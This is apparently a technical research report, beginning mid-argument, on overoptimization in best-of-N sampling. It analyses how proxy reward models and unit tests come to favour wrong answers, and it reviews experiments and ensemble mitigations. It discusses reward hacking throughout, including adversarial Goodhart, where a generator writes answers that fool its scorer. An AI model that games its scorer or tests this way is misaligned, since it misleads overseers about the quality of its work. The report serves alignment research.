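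Light-tailed error can't produce overoptimization if it is independent of quality. The tested scorers looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had found overoptimization with their smaller scorers. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy tails that the open ones lack.

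### Correct and incorrect answers with different spreads

Mathematics and programming problems are a simpler case because each answer is either correct or incorrect. If correct answers have a gold score of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the expected gold score is the chance that best-of-N outputs a correct answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between correct and incorrect answers. If a fraction p of the generator's answers are correct, a pool of N contains about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. The output is correct exactly when the best-rated correct answer is rated higher than the best-rated incorrect one.

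The average quality of the ratings decides what happens at small N. With N = 2, selection matters only if one answer is correct and the other isn't, so accuracy improves if the correct answer wins more than half of such pairs. At large N the contest is between two extremes. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log m}.$$

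As m grows, the standard deviation adds more and more to the highest rating, while the mean's contribution stays the same. The group with the wider spread of ratings therefore eventually produces the highest one, even if its mean is much lower.

This gives four phases for normally distributed ratings:

| Mean rating of correct answers | Spread of their ratings | Accuracy at small N | Accuracy as N grows without limit |
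|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Wider | Rises | Goes to 100% |
| Lower | Wider | Falls | Goes to 100% |
| Higher | Narrower | Rises | Goes to 0% |
| Lower | Narrower | Falls | Goes to 0% |

True quality rises and then falls as N grows when correct answers have a higher average score but incorrect answers' scores vary more. Some incorrect answers are obvious failures and score very low, while a few look excellent and score very high. Best-of-N never selects the low-scoring answers, so only the scorer's overestimates affect the output.

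If the two spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean eventually supplies the top-rated answer. The general version of the theory requires only continuous distributions whose maxima converge to one of the three standard limiting forms. It adds to the heavy-tail theorems by showing that accuracy can keep improving even when the ratings as a whole are heavy-tailed, as long as the correct answers dominate the tail. The improvement is slow, though. With a perfect scorer, the chance of failure is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, whereas with normal ratings it shrinks roughly as a power of N.

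To estimate where the incorrect answers catch up, Yano and colleagues set the two extremes equal and solve for N, ignoring the sizes of the two groups. The result is

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. It is extremely sensitive to the spreads. With a difference of 1 between the means, a difference of 0.3 between the standard deviations gives an n* of about 259, and a difference of 0.2 gives about 268,000. At 0.1 it is about 5 × 10²¹, far beyond any number of samples that anyone could draw. Two scorers that look almost identical on ordinary answers can thus differ completely in whether an experimenter ever sees a decline.

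Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale and not as the exact N with the best accuracy. The difference can be large. Suppose that half of the answers are correct, with ratings of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and that the incorrect ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. Calculating the accuracy numerically gives:

| N | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 259 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
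| Accuracy | 50% | 61% | 71% | 68% | 64% | 57% | 43% |

Accuracy peaks at an N between 10 and 20, well below n* = 259, and returns to its 50% baseline only at several thousand samples. A designer who stopped at n* here would overshoot the peak, though accuracy would still be well above that of a single answer.

By N = 10,000 the accuracy has fallen below that of a single answer. This happens because the errors in this example depend on quality, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. If error were independent of quality, even if it were heavy-tailed, both groups would have the same spread, the group with the higher mean would keep its lead, and accuracy could not fall below that of a single answer.

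### Only dependent error can take gold below the baseline

The proof is short. Let F(u) be the fraction of the generator's answers that score below u. An answer with gold score v and error X beats N − 1 others with probability F(v + X)^(N−1). Averaging over the errors that such an answer might have gives a selection weight,

$$w(v) = N\;\mathbb{E}\big[F(v+X)^{N-1}\big],$$

which is how many times more often answers of quality v appear among the winners than among the generator's ordinary answers. The average weight over all answers is 1, so the winner's expected gold score exceeds the baseline by exactly the covariance between weight and quality:

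$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold of winner}] - \text{baseline} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(w(\text{gold}),\, \text{gold}\big).$$

If the error is independent of quality, X has the same distribution for every v. A better answer is then as likely to get a lucky or unlucky error as a worse one, but it starts from a higher v, so w never falls as v rises. The covariance of w and v therefore can't be negative, and expected gold never drops below the baseline, whatever the distribution of the error and however large N gets. This holds for each prompt separately, so it also holds for a curve averaged over many prompts.

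If the error depends on quality, the equation still holds, but the weight may fall as quality rises. If the expected gold score is below the baseline, the weight does fall on balance, so the composite outputs bad answers more often, relative to how often the generator writes them, than good ones. If the expected gold score has returned to the baseline, selection at that N favors neither good nor bad answers on balance. A decline that stops short of the baseline is weaker evidence, because either heavy-tailed independent error or dependent error could have caused it. As far as anyone has reported, the averaged 2022 curves that fell stopped short of the baseline.

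A scorer can give its highest ratings to bad answers even when its average ratings for good and bad answers are both correct. Suppose that half of the answers are good (gold 1) and the scorer rates them all at 1. The other half are bad (gold −1), and the scorer rates nine-tenths of these at −2 and one-tenth at 8. The bad answers' average rating is −1, which matches their gold score, so checking only the average error in each group would reveal no problem. But best-of-N picks a bad answer whenever the pool contains one rated 8. Expected gold rises from 0 at N = 1 to 0.55 at N = 4, falls below 0 at N = 14, and is −0.99 at N = 100.

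Making the error smaller can also make the outcome worse, as a counterexample in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows. Suppose gold follows a standard normal distribution and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, the winner's gold score grows without limit as N grows. Now suppose the error is removed for every answer whose gold score is above 1 or below −1. The scorer now rates the best answers perfectly, but error can no longer raise their ratings. An excellent answer needs a gold score of 10 to reach a rating of 10, which is far rarer than a mediocre answer with an error of about 9. As N grows, the winner is therefore almost always a mediocre answer, and its gold score stops growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but under these assumptions it should be 1, because answers near the top of the mediocre range need the smallest errors.) Gold still stays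 above its baseline in this example, so dependent error makes a fall below the baseline possible but doesn't guarantee one.

Several readers of *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* doubted that a proxy's errors could realistically be independent of true quality. One gave the example of smiling faces, which normally indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world full of lifeless replicas. A proxy may track quality in the situations for which people chose it and be unrelated or even opposed to quality elsewhere. Thomas and Kwa agreed that independence is a strong assumption, but they had adopted it to show that a proxy can fail even when its errors are unrelated to quality. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the assumption and classifies Goodhart effects by strength.

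Error could come to depend on quality because the features that raise a rating may take up room that the answer needed for something else. Gao and colleagues compare their results to a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some of the features that people care about. Resources are limited, so increasing the measured features reduces the unmeasured ones, and under certain conditions the loss has no limit. For example, if an answer of fixed length uses more of its words on confident phrasing and headings, it has fewer left for the explanation, so the same choice raises its rating and lowers its quality.

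### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It goes back to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Researchers often use Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy, which divides the law into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues used these forms to interpret the two constants in their formula for the gold curve, R(d) = d(α − βd).

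In regressional Goodhart, selection favors noise as well as quality, so the winner's true quality falls short of its proxy score. Gao and colleagues associate this effect with α. Since the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, they use the difference between its slope and α to measure how much of the selection goes to noise. The normal case fits this well, because the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never turns down. Heavy-tailed independent error is also regressional, but it does make the gold curve turn down, so a falling gold curve does not rule out a purely regressional cause.

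Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, although at some length the extra words stop helping. They attribute most of β, and with it the fall in their gold scores, to this form of Goodhart. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives the same explanation for best-of-N and attributes the high ratings of such answers to spurious correlations. In this case, error and quality in the equation above are dependent. How far the gold score falls depends on the quality of these unfamiliar answers. If extra length merely stops helping, the gold score may only level off, but if very long answers are worse than average, it can drop below the baseline.

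Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case lengthening an answer wouldn't improve it. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. The two look alike in best-of-N because a preference for length selects both informative candidates and padded ones, so the padding acts as noise.

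In adversarial Goodhart, the system under selection actively manipulates the proxy. For best-of-N, this would mean a generator that writes answers to fool the scorer. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their GPT-3-era models to be capable of this, but they thought more capable models might be, and warned that their scaling laws could then stop holding.

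## Later experiments: where true quality falls, levels off or keeps rising

Only an experiment can show whether the gold score falls with a particular scorer, because the result depends on that scorer's errors. Since 2022 researchers have repeated the measurement with a much larger gold model, with correct answers in place of a gold model, and with several scorers combined. In some of these experiments true quality peaked within a few hundred samples. In the most recent test of current reward models, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples, although it fell steeply on some problems.

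### A gold model at least 17 times larger than its proxies

The 2022 proxies may have shared mistakes with their gold model. Aouad and colleagues used proxies that were less similar to the gold model. Their gold scorer is a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

A small Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. About a third of the prompts concerned coding. Pairing the answers gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all, and in the main runs the answer with the higher gold score always won. The researchers then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and measured best-of-N up to N = 8,192, a KL divergence of 8 nats.

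To find out how much the training data limits the benefit of selection, the researchers recorded each proxy's peak gain, meaning the highest average gold score at any N they tried, relative to the baseline. It grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of training comparisons. This is very slow growth, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so those results hardly distinguish the two. With the larger proxies, the square root was more clearly the better fit. When the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, the peak gain still grew in much the same way.

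Their theory derives the slow growth from a bound on the gain in gold score:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL budget and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The K in the formula limits the gain from selection, because even with a perfect scorer, moving K nats away from the generator can raise a normally distributed score by at most σ√(2K) on average. The logarithm reflects the limited information available to the scorer. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and in this model they give no information about any other answer. If p were 1% (an invented figure), 600 comparisons would support selection up to an N of about 35, and 300,000 would support it up to about 16,000.

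Past that point the bound is flat, which rules out further gain but leaves open whether more samples do harm. The scorer that the theory uses to come close to the bound can't be overoptimized. It rates each answer at its expected gold score given the comparisons, so the winner's expected gold score equals its expected proxy score. The winner's proxy score never falls as N grows, so its expected gold score doesn't either. Under the theory's assumptions, a shortage of data only makes the gold curve level off sooner. For the curve to fall, the scorer must also misestimate gold scores from its data, for example by giving confident high ratings to answers unlike any it has seen.

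The peak gains don't show whether that happened here, because if a proxy's gold score was still rising at N = 8,192, that endpoint would count as its peak. Aouad and colleagues plot gold and proxy curves for four of their smallest proxies, but they don't give the N of each peak or the size of any later fall in the text. The study is good evidence of how high selection can raise quality with a given amount of data, but much weaker evidence of what happens to quality after the peak.

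### Six current reward models, with correct answers as gold

Yano and colleagues used questions with checkable answers and took correctness as the gold standard, so they needed no gold model. Their data came from a public collection with 10,000 answers per problem, covering 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems come from school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Six open reward models, all near the top of a public ranking, rated the answers. To estimate accuracy at each N, the researchers drew N answers from the 10,000, recorded whether the top-rated one was correct, and repeated this 1,000 times.

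They tabulate accuracy for four of the six scorers, both over all problems and over those with reward hacking. They use that term for cases where accuracy rises and then falls because wrong answers get the highest ratings.

| Scorer | Problems | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | All | 32.6% | 35.1% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Skywork 4B | All | 33.1% | 35.4% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
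| Skywork 8B | All | 33.5% | 36.4% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| Allen AI 8B | All | 31.5% | 33.0% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| Skywork 1.7B | With hacking | 15.8% | 16.3% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| Skywork 4B | With hacking | 25.2% | 25.9% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork 8B | With hacking | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI 8B | With hacking | 19.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

Across all problems, accuracy with each of the four scorers rose at every doubling of N from 32 to 8,192. The gains were small, with the best scorer adding six percentage points from 256 times as many samples. A fifth scorer, RAMO, showed reward hacking particularly often, and for some combinations of generator and scorer, average accuracy began to fall as N increased.

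On the problems with hacking, accuracy peaked at N = 256 for two of the Skywork models and at 512 for the third. With the Allen AI model, it was already falling at 32. These losses don't show in the overall average because gains on other problems are larger. The same composite, with the same scorer, can therefore be past its peak on one problem and still improving on another, so a rising average doesn't prove that selection is helping on every problem.

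The table is better evidence that some problems show hacking than of how much accuracy they typically lose. A draw of 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000, without repeats, contains the pool's top-rated answer 82% of the time, so at the largest N the result for each problem depends mostly on whether that answer is correct. If Yano and colleagues sorted the problems by their measured curves, they would mostly have put a problem in the hacking group when that answer was wrong, which would almost guarantee a low final accuracy for the group.

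How common are they? Yano and colleagues compared the mean and spread of the ratings for correct and incorrect answers, which determine the four phases of their theory if ratings are normal. Their figures give the following shares, two of them by subtraction:

| Mean rating of correct answers | Spread of their ratings | Share of cases | Predicted accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Narrower | 71% | Rises, then falls |
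| Higher | Wider | 18% | Rises |
| Lower | Narrower | 10% | Falls |
| Lower | Wider | 1% | Falls, then rises |

The 71% figure is a prediction about unlimited sampling, not a count of observed falls in accuracy, and the fall may begin far beyond any practical N. The spread is also an unreliable guide to the highest ratings. On the school mathematics problems, all six scorers gave incorrect answers a wider spread of ratings, but the longer tail was on the low side. Much of the extra spread came from very low ratings, which don't affect the output. The ratings also weren't reliably normal. With one generator and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the ratings of incorrect answers passed a test for normality only 8.6% of the time.

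The theory yields a usable rule for when to stop sampling, and the rule needs no answer key. After at least 32 answers, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the ratings and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other curve is wider, it estimates the N at which the best-rated incorrect answer catches up with the best-rated correct one, and stops there. With a limit of 8,192 samples, this used 21% to 32% less compute and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the problems with hacking, it recovered only part of the loss. With the smallest Skywork model, it raised accuracy on those problems from 3.7% to 7.9%, compared with 16.3% at the peak.

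### The peak at 400 samples in 2021

OpenAI had already seen true quality peak before the 2022 experiment, in a study where the gold standard was whether answers were actually correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model of the same size, which they called a verifier, to predict these labels. At test time, they selected the solution that the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

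The share of test problems solved rose until N reached 400 (5 nats) and then started to decline. The paper gives no figure for the decline. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefit of a wider search. The generator hadn't learned to fool the verifier, though, because the researchers had trained it beforehand, only on human-written solutions.

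In this experiment, the verifier's training labels and the gold standard both counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, even if its reasoning was flawed. The decline must therefore have come from the verifier misjudging unusual solutions, not from training it on the wrong standard.

Five years later, Yano and colleagues found average accuracy still rising at about twenty times this N, on a set of problems that includes some from GSM8K. Better scorers are a plausible explanation, since the 2021 verifier was trained on only about 7,500 problems. But the generators and the mix of problems also changed, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the scorer's effect.

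### Tests that wrong code can pass

For code, the scorer can be a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the tests supplied with HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the scorer. The gold standard was HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same tasks. The system generated programs until one passed the HumanEval tests or it reached a limit of K attempts, with K as high as 200.

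This is nearly best-of-K with only two possible ratings, pass and fail. The difference is that the system returns nothing if every attempt fails. Because passing programs all tie for the top rating, more sampling can't push the winner further into a tail of extreme scores. Suppose that on a given task a single attempt is correct and passes with probability c, and is wrong but passes with probability f. Then

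$$\Pr(\text{correct output}) = \frac{c}{c+f}\,\big[1-(1-c-f)^K\big].$$

More attempts raise the chance that at least one program passes, but the fraction of passing programs that are correct stays at c/(c+f). Accuracy on the task therefore rises towards that fraction and never falls.

Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that passed the tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. For several weak models, the ceiling is so low that even unlimited sampling would leave accuracy below that of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The ten wrong programs the researchers inspected included some with ordinary bugs that the basic tests happened to miss. One was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers, and the tests contained only whole numbers. Others mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large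 inputs.

A downturn did appear once the researchers counted the harm from wrong code. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no program, and a negative value to a wrong program that passed. When the harm from wrong code was four times the value of correct code, the best K was 5 or less for all four Llama and Code Llama models in their main comparison. When the harm was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

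The reason lies in how difficulty varies between tasks. Easy tasks produce a correct program within a few attempts. The tasks that remain are hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. A made-up example shows the effect. Let half the tasks be easy, with c = 0.5 and f = 0, and half be hard, with c = 0.01 and f = 0.02:

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 3 | 10 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
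| Share of tasks with a correct program | 26% | 45% | 54% | 67% |
| Average value if wrong code costs 4 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.19 | −0.66 |

Both rows describe the same outputs. Judged by accuracy, the system improves throughout, but judged by a standard that penalises hidden bugs, it peaks at three attempts and ends up worse than useless. So whether a composite is overoptimized depends on the gold standard as well as on the composite. A designer who had to deploy the code would see a severe conflict between the tests and the intended goal that a designer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

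The best K varied widely between models. The share of wrong programs rose sharply with K for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. People wrote their tests, whereas tests written by a language model might reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

### Do different scorers make the same mistakes?

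Suppose an engineer replaced one scorer with another of equal quality. If the wrong answers that win at large N were specific to the first scorer, different wrong answers would now win, and it would be hard to describe the composite as pursuing anything beyond the rating of whichever scorer it contains. If the scorers shared their errors, the same kind of wrong answer would keep winning. For example, if both rated long answers too highly, the composite would seem to have a stable goal of producing long answers.

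Researchers can separate the two kinds of error with an ensemble, a group of scorers that each rate every answer. Averaging the ratings reduces errors that differ between scorers, because one scorer's overrating tends to offset another's underrating. It does not reduce errors that all the scorers share. In the earlier example with independent normal error and equal variances, averaging five scorers raises the winner's gold score at N = 1,000 from 2.29 to 2.96 if their errors are all independent, and to 2.56 if half the error variance is shared.

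Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of proxies in a version of the 2022 experiment built from open models. The gold scorer was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and the generator had 1.4 billion parameters. Most of the best-of-N results concern proxies with 44 million parameters. Each ensemble contained five proxies that started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in random seed, which set the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. In half the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

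They compared three ways of combining the five ratings:

- The average.
- The lowest of the five.
- The average minus a penalty for disagreement, equal in the main runs to half the variance of the ratings.

For example, suppose all five scorers rate answer A at 1, while four rate answer B at 0.8 and the fifth badly overrates it at 3.8. B scores higher on the average, with 1.4 against 1. A scores higher on the lowest rating, with 1 against 0.8, and on the penalised average, with 1 against 0.68. But if all five scorers rated B at 1.4, B would score higher under every rule.

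Coste and colleagues tested up to N = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. They saw no overoptimization when they used the lowest rating or the penalised average, with or without reversed labels. The plain average also avoided it when the labels were clean, but not when a quarter of them were reversed. At the largest N, ensembles improved on a single proxy's gold score by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy.

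These results suggest that most of the harmful errors were specific to individual scorers. Under the lowest-rating rule, an answer wins only if all five scorers rate it highly, so the rule would have made little difference if all five had overrated the same bad answers. The scorers shared nearly everything, including their data and its mislabelled examples, but different random seeds were enough to make them overrate different answers. I would therefore hesitate to infer a systematic goal from the mistakes of any one such scorer.

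Two limits of the 2022 experiment also apply here and weaken this conclusion. The curves may turn downward beyond the largest N tested, and this experiment could not have detected a bias that the ensemble shared with the gold model, such as a preference for length.

Reinforcement learning gives more direct evidence of shared errors. Coste and colleagues also trained the generator against their ensembles, which takes it much further from its starting point than best-of-N does. The lowest-rating and penalised rules reduced overoptimization in this training, but removed it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. Overoptimization under the lowest-rating rule means that the lowest of the five ratings rose while the gold score fell, so all five scorers increasingly overrated the answers. Such answers were apparently too rare in the generator's ordinary output for best-of-12,500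 to find them often enough to matter, but training could make them common.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested scorers that differed even less. Again using reinforcement learning, it compared three separate reward models with a single model that had three scoring layers on top. Both did better than a single scorer and reached similar gold scores, so much of the benefit remained even when the three scorers shared almost all of their parameters. This fits the idea that ensembles mainly remove random errors from training, which vary even between scoring layers on the same network. It gives no reason to expect ensembles to remove a bias that comes from the pretrained model or the human labels.

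A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues states its more cautious conclusion in its title, *Helping or herding? Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking*. *From Curiosity to Caution* also reports that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and adds the practical objection that organisations typically train only one reward model for each domain. Most composites in use would then have no second score to compare with the first.

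### The turning points and the number of samples people draw

The measured turning points vary widely:

| Study | Scorer | Gold standard | Largest N | True quality was highest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | One verifier | Correct final answer | Over 400 | About 400 |
| Stroebl and colleagues | Basic unit tests | Extended tests, with wrong code costing 4 | 200 | 5 or fewer |
| Coste and colleagues | Lowest of five ratings | 7B reward model | 12,500 | No fall seen |
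| Yano and colleagues, all problems | Four current reward models | Correct answer | 8,192 | Still rising |
| Yano and colleagues, problems with hacking | Four current reward models | Correct answer | 8,192 | Between 32 or fewer and 512 |

Published uses of best-of-N mostly stay below the higher of these numbers. *WebGPT* took the best of 64 answers. Cobbe and colleagues normally used 100, a quarter of the N at which their verifier peaked, because it gave most of the benefit with modest compute. With learned scorers and N of this size, more selection has usually improved answers on average, and the composite would serve its designer's intent fairly well. The clearest exception is code that has to be free of hidden bugs, where even ten attempts can be too many. Another is the hacking problems in the Allen AI results, where accuracy was already declining at 32.

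The computation required keeps N low, even when overoptimization is not a concern. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional sample increases reward by less, while the computation needed for generation keeps growing. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or about 42 minutes per prompt. At the same rate, 100 answers to a prompt would take about 20 seconds.

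## Which goal best predicts the chosen answer at each N

What goal best-of-N pursues is a separate question from whether it gives people good answers. A composite could pursue its scorer's rating all along and still produce excellent answers at every N that anyone tries. One way to settle which goal it pursues is to suppose in turn that it pursues quality, the rating, or the scorer's errors, and check which supposition best predicts the answers it produces.

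### Goals as predictions

The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, where Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls it the intentional stance. The strategy is to predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. In Dennett's view, anything whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. He applies it to people, clams, chess computers and, as a degenerate case, thermostats.

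A goal's predictions can be useful without being exact. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. Assuming that the opponent wants to win narrows the options to those few. A fair measure of a goal's predictive power should therefore give credit for raising the probability of what happens.

Dennett also argues that predicting a thing's behaviour from a goal isn't enough to justify attributing the goal to it. We could perfectly predict the behaviour of the lectern in his lecture room by saying that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is there now. But we already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we made up the desire to fit. For best-of-N, this means choosing the candidate goals before looking at the outputs, and counting only what a goal adds to the prediction we could make without it.

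### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and three co-authors turned Dennett's idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the supposed goal.
2. For every average utility that a system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
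3. Of all these policies, take the one that gives the system's actual decisions the highest average log-probability.
4. Subtract the average log-probability that a uniform random guess would give them.

The second step is there because a system can pursue a goal badly. A single model of a perfect agent would fail to recognise a clumsy one, so the method builds a model for each level of success. Making each model as random as possible (giving it the highest entropy) avoids assuming anything about the system beyond that level of success. For a single decision d in situation s, these models all have the form

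$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}.$$

At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. With a negative β it favours the worst option.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let the utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is

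$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50.$$

A coin toss would score log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG for cheese is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always found the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Adding ten to every utility leaves MEG unchanged, and so does doubling every utility, because a different β makes up for the change in scale. MEG also ignores direction. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −log 2, so a system that reliably minimises a quantity scores as high as one that reliably maximises it. The paper suggests in a footnote that the score could be made negative whenever the system does worse than chance, but uses the unsigned version for simplicity. For best-of-N, the sign is worth keeping because it distinguishes a composite that selects for quality from one that selects against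 it.

A high MEG for a goal doesn't prove that anyone optimised the system for that goal. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent followed an optimal policy across a small grid to reach a goal region of one to four squares at the edge of a cliff. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its path better.

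### The generator in place of the uniform guess

For language, a uniform guess is a poor baseline. Almost all strings of characters are gibberish, so any goal that favoured readable text would appear to predict the composite's answers very well, even though the generator would have written readable text anyway. The natural replacement is the generator's own distribution, which the composite's answers follow at N = 1. This baseline also allows for the possibility that the composite has no goal beyond the generator's habits, in which case no goal would predict the answers better than the baseline does.

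Let q(y) be the probability that the generator writes answer y, and let u(y) be the quantity that the composite supposedly pursues. The models to fit are then

$$p_b(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{b\,u(y)}}{Z(b)}, \qquad Z(b) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{b\,u}\big],$$

where b plays the part of β. Each model moves the generator's distribution towards a given average of u while changing it as little as possible in KL divergence. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) includes a proof that this form, called an exponential tilt, gives the highest expected reward within a limit on KL divergence. With a uniform q it reduces to the models that MEG uses.

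The gain from supposing that the composite pursues u is the average log-probability of its outputs under the best-fitting model, minus their average log-probability under the generator:

$$G_u(N) = \max_b\ \big\{\, b\,\mathbb{E}_N[u] - \log Z(b) \,\big\}.$$

Here E_N[u] is the average of u among best-of-N's outputs. The best b is positive if that average is above the generator's, negative if it is below, and zero if they are equal, in which case the gain is also zero. The gain can't exceed the KL divergence between the selected answers and the generator's.

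We have to choose u before seeing the outputs, as the lectern example shows. Otherwise, we could set u to the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's frequency after selection to its frequency before, and it would reach the maximum gain for any system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* similarly warns that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal very little.

### Gold, proxy and error compared

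The calculation below is new to this report. It applies the modified measure to the invented example from the opening section, in which 80% of the generator's answers are ordinary, 19% are good and 1% are exploits that the scorer overrates by three points.

Take the proxy score at N = 11, where the winners average 1.019. The three kinds of answer have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, which gives

$$G_{\text{proxy}}(11) = \max_b\ \big\{\, 1.019\,b - \log\!\big(0.80 + 0.19\,e^{b} + 0.01\,e^{2b}\big) \big\}.$$

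The maximum is at b = 2.230, where Z(b) = 3.431. The gain is therefore 2.230 × 1.019 − log 3.431 = 2.272 − 1.233 = 1.04 nats. In other words, the outputs are on average (taking the geometric mean) about 2.8 times as probable under the proxy model as under the generator. The same steps with gold and error give the other two models:

| Kind of answer | Generator | Best-of-11 | Proxy model | Gold model | Error model |
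|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 8.6% | 23.3% | 29.4% | 72.4% |
| Good | 19% | 80.9% | 51.5% | 70.5% | 17.2% |
| Exploit | 1% | 10.5% | 25.2% | 0.04% | 10.5% |
| Gain in nats | | | 1.04 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

None of the three models is exactly right. The gold model predicts good answers best, but it predicts almost no exploits, when one output in ten is one. The error model predicts the number of exploits correctly, but it can't explain why good answers so often beat ordinary ones, because the scorer makes no error on either.

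At other values of N the gains are as follows, with a minus sign where the best b is negative:

| N | Proxy | Gold | Error | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.04 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 1.23 |
| 22 | 1.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.69 |
| 53 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.83 | −0.81 | 2.27 | 2.87 |
| 1,000 | 4.60 | −4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |

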